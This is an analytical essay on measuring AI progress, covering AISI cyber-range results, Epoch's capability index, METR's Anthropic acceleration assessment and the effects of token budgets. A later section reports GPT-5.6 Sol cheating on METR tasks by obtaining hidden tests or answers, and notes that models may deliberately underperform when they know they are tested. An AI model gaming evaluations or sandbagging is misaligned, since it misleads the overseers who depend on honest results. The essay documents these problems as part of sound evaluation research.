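The true success rates may be less extreme than 0% and 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of solving 12 runs out of 12, and one that succeeds 76% of the time has about the same chance of solving 11 out of 11. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times out of ten, its true success rate could be as high as 26% by the same standard.

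A long chain of steps helps explain why success can jump suddenly, but the improvement behind this jump was still large. If Zero Energy took 32 equally hard and independent steps, even a rise from 26% to 76% would require the failure rate on each step to fall from about 4.1% to 0.8%, or nearly fivefold, in about two months. A rise from 5% to 95% would require it to fall more than fiftyfold.

A simpler explanation for the jump could be that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked one skill the attack requires. It would then fail every time, however well it did the rest, and a successor with that skill could succeed every time. AISI's observation that the newer models ran experiments and built their own tools is consistent with this. The best evidence would be where Sol's runs ended. If they all stopped at the same place, the two models may differ mainly in one ability, but if they stopped at many different places,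 GPT-6 Astra is probably more reliable throughout.

Both explanations may be partly right. McFadyen and colleagues compared newer models with older ones on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. The newer models solved tasks that the older ones could not, and were more consistent on the tasks they were able to solve. Both gains were larger on the harder tasks.

The share of complete runs is a poor predictor of the next jump because it can stay at zero while a model gets steadily closer to the end. The average number of steps completed shows progress earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 was already halfway through The Last Ones in February 2026, two months before any model finished it.

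### What the models did not have to face

Zero Energy was easier than AISI had intended. AISI meant the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first and work inwards from there, but a misconfigured router in the range let them reach protected internal systems without doing so. On The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, AISI gave the models access to the network from the start. None of the three ranges therefore shows a model completing an attack from outside the network. The router error might also have contributed to the jump between generations, if the newer models took advantage of it and GPT-5.6 Sol did not.

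AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do without them, which is more than an ordinary customer could get.

The most important thing missing from these tests is probably an active defender. Zero Energy had automatic endpoint protection, but it had no security team, and no person or AI system responded to alerts. In April, AISI said its future ranges would include real-time incident response, but it has not yet added this. The earlier ranges were easier still because they had no defensive tools and did not penalize models for setting off alerts. RAND also recommends testing models against active defenders, because ranges of passive, vulnerable systems may soon be saturated.

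An attack with many steps gives the defender many chances to detect it. If each of 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone, the chance of at least one alert would be 81%. At 1% per step, it would be 28%. The defender also needs time to act on the alert. GPT-6 Astra's median run would have given a security team nearly two days, while GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest would have been over within a working day. Having to stay hidden might slow a model down or make some steps impossible.

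Other features of Zero Energy make it hard to compare with a real company. AISI turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they didn't work well with the range's virtual machines, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Both probably made the attack easier. The network was also small, with no real users, no build-up of old systems and no cloud services, which could have made the attack easier or harder. Old and forgotten systems often give an attacker more ways in, and cloud services have weaknesses of their own. In a separate AISI project, one frontier model could work out, for under £150 in tokens, a five-step attack that used a misconfiguration and would have exposed other users' data.

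The goal was also narrow. The models had to gain administrative control of the research section, which would put an attacker in a strong position, but they didn't have to find and copy valuable data or stay in the network for weeks.

AISI's results could also understate what an attacker could do with these models. The models might do better with a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering them, and AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. It has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other developers' models.

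## Has the pace of improvement increased?

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy test, while GPT-6 Astra, about two months newer, solved it every time. A leap on one test doesn't show whether AI progress as a whole has sped up. Broader measures show a fairly clear acceleration in 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models. Progress has probably accelerated again since late 2025, but the evidence for this depends heavily on data from Anthropic, most of which the company has not published.

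### A jump, a steeper line or a curve

People who say that progress has accelerated may mean one of three things. They may mean that one model improved more than usual and that improvement then continued at the old rate. They may mean that the doubling time dropped once, say from seven months to four, and stayed there. Or they may mean that each doubling takes less time than the last.

Suppose the best models have been gaining 14 points a year on an index where a straight line corresponds to a constant doubling time. The table shows how many points they would gain after each kind of change. I made up the numbers so that all three changes give the same gain at six months.

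| Time since the change | Jump of 5 points, then 14 a year | Steady 24 a year | Rate that keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 months | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 6 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 year | 19 | 24 | 34 |
| 2 years | 33 | 48 | 108 |

In the first six months, the columns never differ by more than about four points. On a real index of this kind, a single model's score is uncertain by about three points in either direction, and a new record is set only every seven or eight weeks. An analyst would therefore have to choose between forecasts that end up 75 points apart using only three or four noisy scores.

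### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI is the main index that people use for this question. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks, which lets it cover a longer period than any one test. It uses item response theory, the exam designers' method that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model should score 50% when C equals D. Epoch estimates all three values from benchmark scores, so the index doesn't require data on how long tasks take humans.

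Two models can be compared even if they never took the same benchmark. Suppose models A and B both took an old benchmark, and B and C both took a harder new one. B's two scores help show how much harder the new benchmark is, which places A and C on the same scale. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch refits the scale as new results come in, so a model's score can change after its release. This may be why GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in an early comparison and 169 by November. Researchers also write new benchmarks in response to what models can already do, and dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, suggests that this could make the index rise in a straighter line than real progress does. Lewis's objection to unequal intervals applies here too.

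### The break in 2024

In an early analysis of the index, Epoch fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 models that set records between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the lines met in April 2024, and growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch used statistical criteria that penalise the extra parameters. Two lines still scored better than one in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion. But the speed-up could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and Epoch had not compared the two-line fit with a smooth curve.

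Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight curves on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, scored the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

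The 2024 acceleration was probably both a sudden jump in capabilities and a faster pace of improvement afterwards. However, several curves in which the pace keeps increasing fit the data nearly as well, and Epoch could not settle on a growth rate.

In Epoch's September 2026 figures, reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and other models by 6. When the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, their trend line was already almost five points above the line for other models, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in February 2024. The earlier analysis required the lines to meet, so it could only represent a jump by starting the steeper line too soon. This may be why it found a bend several months before the first reasoning model.

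### What did 169 and 174 do to the trend?

The 14-point line fitted well for almost two years. In the summer of 2026, the best models seemed to be falling behind it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored 161 and 162 in July, when the line was above 163, and neither beat the record Claude Fable 5 set in June.

Two models then scored above the trend line. GPT-6 Astra scored 169, while the line predicted about 165 for early September. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, while the line predicted 168 for its release in November, so it was about five months ahead of the trend. Epoch's 90% prediction interval for that week ran from 164.5 to 174.1, which puts Fable 5.2 at the upper edge. If the old trend still holds, about one model in twenty should score above that interval.

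When I add both scores to the 13 that Epoch used and refit the line, the slope rises from 14 to about 16 points a year. This increase is modest, and the figure is rough because the newer scores come from a later version of the scale and I may have missed a record in between. A steeper trend could explain why two models are above the line, but so could a one-time jump or, less often, luck.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

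Epoch's index covers all developers. METR looked for a speed-up at one of them in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. The team measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which also has scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

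METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

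Epoch's data suggest that Anthropic also sped up partly because it was catching up with the rest of the industry. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was about four points below the industry's trend line, and a year later Fable 5.2 was six points above it, so Anthropic improved faster than the trend over that year. This also helps explain how Anthropic sped up so much while the ECI stayed nearly straight until the autumn. Only one of the 13 record-setting models that Epoch's trend is based on, Claude Fable 5, came from Anthropic.

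Something similar has happened with revenue. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* points out that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, so did the combined growth rate, which can happen without either company growing faster. If Anthropic keeps its lead and its current pace, the ECI trend should steepen in the same way.

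### Is AI itself the cause?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but says this is very uncertain. If total progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, then by that estimate it would be only about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution. METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

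Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind this. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal and describe the missing evidence in general terms. It also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the question.

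Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to work out what METR's estimate would imply. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material. Progress depends on better methods and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If those matter about equally and only labour speeds up, methods improve faster by the square root of that speedup, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast.

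Cotra then raises this to roughly ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve. I wouldn't give this agreement much weight, because people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up, and Cotra's estimate could easily have been half or twice as large.

Anthropic's researchers don't all favour the same explanation, either. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, one as the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation that appears in the published report only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

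Anthropic had been more cautious in its public statements than in its private ones. Its public risk report in August said that AI had significantly sped up research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up factor of 1.97. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. METR thought the company might plausibly have crossed that threshold by July, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

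### Or did Anthropic just build Mythos?

A new tier of models, such as Mythos, could produce a jump without a lasting change in pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone are consistent with this explanation. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But he argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out, because they kept improving faster than the old rate after Mythos appeared. These models also helped raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

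dprkay accepts that a jump alone doesn't fit, but redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. This matched the data well too. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from Mythos gave a slope of 1.69 times. On this reading, Anthropic did speed up, but part of what looks like a doubled pace was a single step.

METR states that training compute did not start growing faster. If Mythos had been a jump caused by an unusually large training run, the compute data should have shown it. As dprkay points out, though, the statement could be only about a change in slope rather than a one-time jump, and it's hard to tell without seeing the data.

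The two readings are so close that the next few releases may not show which is right. METR's trend rises by about 29 points a year, which implies roughly 15 before the speed-up. The milder speed-up, 1.63 times, would give about 25. That difference of four points a year is not much larger than the uncertainty in one model's score. I find the combination of a jump and a milder speed-up at least as plausible as METR's single steeper line, since Epoch found the same combination in 2024. Dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. That would suggest the rate keeps rising, but it's a guess about a few months of data.

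### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Later in November, a very different measure showed a much larger break. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. *Loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, and is the logarithm of *perplexity*. A perplexity of four means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely tokens.

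*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI only make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict data, so developers should track how well their models predict it.

Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to pretraining loss for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by roughly 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times.

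At least some of this speed-up has a fairly ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, in much the same way. On this account, the slow progress before 2026 was unusual. Spreading the whole improvement since GPT-3.5 evenly over the period gives about 0.045 a year, which is twice the early rate rather than seven times.

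Anthropic's figures, published on December 4, fit this explanation. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

### Why didn't the capability indices bend as sharply?

Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI) has a break in early 2026, although test scores might have been expected to rise sharply then if OpenAI's models suddenly became so much better at prediction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a December 5 note in which three METR researchers proposed an explanation for the mismatch.

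They think models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason before answering. Improving this raises benchmark scores but barely affects the loss. OpenAI may have made most of its progress this way while its pretraining did not improve, then gained more from pretraining in 2026. The indices let models use as many tokens as they need, so they would reflect both kinds of progress and could rise smoothly even as the main source of progress changed.

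Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage, where models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things. For example, Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

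METR treats the note as unfinished research and gave it less review than its reports get. Researchers could test the explanation by giving OpenAI's old and new models the same problems and making them answer without reasoning. If the explanation is right, the models' scores should have risen slowly through 2024 and 2025 and much faster in 2026.

The sevenfold change in loss shows that pretraining could still produce large gains, which many people had doubted. But for now, I wouldn't read it as a sevenfold change in the pace of AI progress.

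### What is driving the pace?

Reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check is the best-supported explanation for the break in 2024. The timing and the example of GPT-4o and o3 both fit this explanation. The acceleration also appeared in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, but not on WeirdML, which gives a model only five tries and no outside tools. Epoch thinks developers may not have trained much for conditions like these. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break.

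Reasoning models also use more computing on each answer. The effect of this is hard to separate from that of reinforcement learning, because the two changes arrived within a few months of each other and reinforcement learning is partly what teaches a model to use a long chain of reasoning. If developers were getting better results mainly by spending more and more on tokens, progress would slow once the spending became too high.

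Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes that most recent gains depend on unsustainable inference spending. A comment on it suggests comparing how fast costs and time horizons double. A task twice as long should cost about twice as much to run, so rising costs are a concern only if they double faster than time horizons. This doesn't seem to be happening with the latest models. GPT-6 Astra did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on coding with a third of the tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy for less than half its predecessor's cost.

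AI help with research can't explain the break in 2024, because the best models then had time horizons of only a few minutes. It is a much more plausible cause of the speed-up since late 2025. It is also the only one of the three causes with an obvious way to keep shortening the doubling time, because each better model could speed up work on the next. This may not happen, because, as Cotra notes, good ideas get harder to find, so AI would have to help more and more just to keep progress at its new rate. METR's shorter doubling times since 2024, and AISI's since late 2024, don't show whether this feedback has begun, because a single change to a faster, constant rate would also explain them.

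In early 2026, some forecasters expected the pace to fall instead. They argued that reinforcement learning had started as a tiny part of training, so developers could increase it greatly with relatively little extra computing. If it used 1% as much computing as pretraining, a hundredfold increase would only double the total computing used for training. The next hundredfold increase would multiply the total by about 50. They expected growth to slow once developers had used up the easy increases, and time horizons to go back to doubling about every seven months by 2027.

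That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. METR's latest doubling time was about 3.6 months, and the newest ECI scores were above the trend. The argument about reinforcement learning may still have been correct. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of training compute is now so high that it may be impossible to double again. If so, pretraining and AI help with research have made up the difference so far, but OpenAI can't repeat the gain from catching up on two years of stalled pretraining.

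## How do budgets, cheating and tests that are too easy distort the scores?

An error that changes every model's measured time horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. But an error that lowers only the newest models' horizons makes progress look slower than it is, and one that raises only those horizons makes it look faster.

### A token cap that costs newer models more

AISI uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens to keep its cyber results comparable, but the cap understates what models can do, especially newer ones. It has little effect on older models, which tend to lose track of what they have done or fail to recover from a mistake, so extra tokens mostly prolong their failures. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with the security company Irregular in which recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.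 The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthens the best models' 80% cyber horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours. It also makes the trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months under the low cap, they would double every 2.9 months under the high one, and would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. On the same assumption, the larger budget makes the best models' horizons about seven times as long now, but would have made them only about two and a half times as long a year earlier. This illustration is rough because AISI's 4.7-month doubling time covers a longer period than the past year.

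A fixed token budget distorts scores partly because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI looked for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and found that the tokens required rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. It estimates that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long one takes billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that separate the best models from the rest. But the relationship is loose. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more within 2.5 million tokens.

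The capped trend shows how much more models can do with the same number of tokens. The other trend is more relevant to risk, because an attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens and wouldn't need much money to continue. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all of them cost less than $60.

### Where extra tokens help less

The understatement is smaller in some other fields. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with larger budgets than evaluators normally use. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the highest.

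| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
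| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two coding benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI found that performance on them rose by about 25% between one million and ten million tokens. Some published Terminal-Bench results come from runs that stopped at around one million tokens, so those scores probably understate what the models can do. On HealthBench, however, using more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

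The number of answers a model may submit also affects its score. McFadyen and colleagues let models keep submitting new answers and counted the best one. On SWE-bench Pro, this raised the average score by 14 points over the first answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 9 points without feedback and 25 when the model could see whether each answer was right. Such feedback can make a model look stronger than it would be in practice on difficult research questions, where there is usually nobody to confirm the answer. It is more realistic for hacking, because an attacker finds out whether an attempt worked.

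### Do better scaffolds raise the horizon?

METR mostly uses two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop. Triframe has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them, then carries out the highest-rated one. Using these scaffolds might seem to disadvantage models, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into Claude Code and Codex and have tuned them for their own models.

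In February 2026, METR (2026) tested whether those products would produce longer horizons. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then compared the results with its earlier measurements, which used the ReAct and Triframe scaffolds. When METR resampled the tasks many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may be slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

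Claude Code and Codex are designed mainly for working with a person who checks in occasionally, but nobody checks in during METR's tests. METR found that GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help to a nonexistent user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of its plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway. When METR raised Claude Code's budget from eight million tokens to 32 million, the time horizon barely changed.

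So METR's choice of scaffold probably doesn't make recent models look much weaker. It may have mattered more for older ones, since AISI found in late 2024 that a better scaffold raised success on SWE-bench by almost 40%. If scaffolds matter less now, a trend measured with a basic scaffold would make the old models look too weak and progress look too fast. AISI's token cap has the opposite effect. METR reduces the problem by choosing a scaffold for each model. In its preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

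### The same name, a stronger model

A developer can also improve a model between the test and the release. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated company attack twice as often as the first checkpoint. AISI warns that a jump in capability doesn't always require a new release.

An evaluator who tests an early checkpoint but plots the result at the model's release date will place that model too low and may exaggerate the next advance. METR, for example, compared Claude Mythos 5 with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Some of the gain it saw could have come from improvements that Anthropic made to Mythos Preview before releasing it.

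### The three horizons of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating most clearly distorted a result when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, shortly before OpenAI released the model in July 2026. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with ReAct.

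The estimated 50% horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with those runs.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that is over 16 months of progress. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

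All three ways of handling runs in which the model cheated have problems. Counting them as failures may make the model look too weak, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and it could also bias the result upwards if the model cheats mainly on tasks it finds too hard.

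Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. Under METR's standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was slightly shorter five months later, which would suggest that progress had stopped. If cheating is counted as success instead, horizons doubled about every five weeks over the same period.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. The evaluation is therefore not independent evidence that the trend continued.

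Cheating can also distort the trend in either direction. If newer models cheat more and METR catches them, counting those runs as failures will increasingly understate their abilities. If METR misses more of the cheating, newer models will look too strong. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

Models could also underperform on purpose, which would make them look weaker than they are. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI systems are typically aware when they are being tested and that capable models may hold back on some evaluations. Holding back might be harder to spot than cheating because a deliberate failure can look like an ordinary one. METR has improved its automated monitors, which look for both.

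### Five tasks above 16 hours

Even without cheating, METR would have had trouble measuring the strongest models of 2026. Only five of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 would take a person 16 hours or more, so METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Mythos Preview was the first model to reach this range. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives METR's estimate for an early version as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is six and a half times the bottom, equivalent to nearly ten months of progress at METR's latest rate. The bottom is below METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. METR thought the tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, but could not support precise comparisons or extrapolation.

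A single task can have a large effect on a model's estimate when the model is near the limit of what the tests can measure. Before its March correction, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing one task might have changed that estimate to about eight or 20 hours.

Progress on an ordinary benchmark seems to slow as models approach the maximum score. A time horizon has no maximum, so when models can do nearly all the test tasks, the estimate may be too high or too low. But if evaluators then leave the strongest models out of the trend because they can't measure them, the trend will tend to understate how fast models are improving.

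New tasks also soon become too easy. METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1 at the end of January 2026 and, in its progress report for December to February, already described the task set as "nearly saturated".

### Leaked answers and familiar topics

A model that has seen a test's answers during training can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, a model that can solve half the tasks unaided and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of all the tasks will score 60% instead of 50%. This problem is likely to grow for a public benchmark, because developers train later models on newer data, which may include more of the answers. Leaks can therefore exaggerate the rate of progress as well as individual scores. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the original repairs.

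METR's horizons show little sign of inflation from leaked tasks. Of its 228 tasks, 34 are public, with a request that developers not train on them. In a note for METR, Barry (2026) recalculated the horizons without those tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, and some went up. If leaks had widely inflated the scores, the horizons should have fallen more consistently. Opus 4.6 was the exception, with a drop of 40%, but Barry thought its results on the public tasks were probably genuine.

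Developers can also train a model on the same kinds of work as the test without seeing the answers, and leaving out public tasks can't detect this. The best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that METR's original set had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. The model would be better at those tasks, but its horizon would overstate how much it had improved at software work in general.

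### Tasks that nobody can pass

Models fail some test questions because the questions themselves are faulty. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to genetics, in which about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A model that missed all the faulty questions and no others would score about 93.5%.

This ceiling hides progress near the top. Lee reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% two years later, a gain of less than four points. If both models got every faulty question wrong, GPT-4 lost 7.1 points on sound questions and GPT-4.1 lost 3.3, less than half as many.

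Faults are common even in carefully built tests. When METR prepared Time Horizon 1.1, it dropped or rewrote about a third of its original tasks. Confusing descriptions and scoring errors mostly make models look weaker, while opportunities to cheat make them look stronger, so the overall effect on METR's earlier time horizon estimates is unclear.

A broken long task lowers a model's 50% horizon, as one would expect, but a very short broken task can raise a strong model's horizon, because failures on short tasks flatten METR's fitted curve. Barry's experiment with Opus 4.6 showed this effect.

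Errors in the software that marks answers can also distort the scores. In METR's comparison of scaffolds, the marking software initially rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR found the mistake by reading runs in which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's usual scaffolds.

### What better tests cost

Raising the token budget is the cheapest way to improve the tests. At AISI's average of about $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 cyber tasks would cost around $3,600 per model. It is hard to decide how large the budget should be, because AISI found that each doubling raises the success rate by about the same amount. Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high at very small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, and falls as the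 budget grows. It rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to work out how large a budget has to be before a low score is informative.

Longer tasks cost much more if people have to do them first. METR pays its contractors at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, according to Lee. Three successful timings for each of 30 such tasks would cost $720,000 if nobody failed, but about half of the attempts at all but the shortest tasks in METR's original study did. Few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for four weeks to do one. The work is also slow compared with AI progress, since four weeks is about a quarter of METR's latest doubling time.

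METR could instead rely on estimates, as it did for most of the long tasks in its November 2026 update, but they are less accurate than measured times. A comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* lists other options, such as training AI judges to estimate a task's difficulty or using data from people's ordinary work. Many of the resulting measures would not be in human hours, so METR might know that AI was making researchers ten times as productive without knowing whether the AI's time horizon was above 200 hours. AI models can't yet take over designing the tests. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful.

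Private test sets protect against leaks, but outsiders can't check the tasks for faults. The tasks also need careful handling, because the evaluator has to send each one to whichever company runs the model. For open models, METR uses only providers that agree not to keep the data. Using only private tasks also makes the estimates noisier, because it leaves fewer tasks.

Human review is the main defence against cheating. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and its own staff to flag suspicious runs. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. This work will grow as tasks and runs get longer.

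Any change to a test also makes new scores harder to compare with old ones, unless the evaluator can test the old models again. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models when it moved to Time Horizon 1.1. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend.

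## Do gains on tests carry over to real work and real targets?

Even a test free of leaks, cheating and faulty tasks can exaggerate how useful a model is to an employer or an attacker. METR's time horizon tasks have complete instructions and are scored by a program. Ordinary software work involves incomplete requirements, old code that nobody fully understands and colleagues who have to approve changes. Attackers on ordinary networks also have to contend with people monitoring them. If models are improving mainly on tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, the doubling times measure something narrower than many readers assume.

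Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople circulate METR's chart online, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR, more cautiously, noted in January 2026 that most projects that take people months require collaboration, which its tasks don't test. It therefore sees no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with normal guidance from a manager.

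Models could do worse on real work than on tests but improve at both equally fast. Their performance on real work would then trail their test performance by a fixed delay. If they improve more slowly on real work, the delay grows. Most of the evidence shows how large the gap is, and much less shows whether it is widening.

### Would the owners accept the code?

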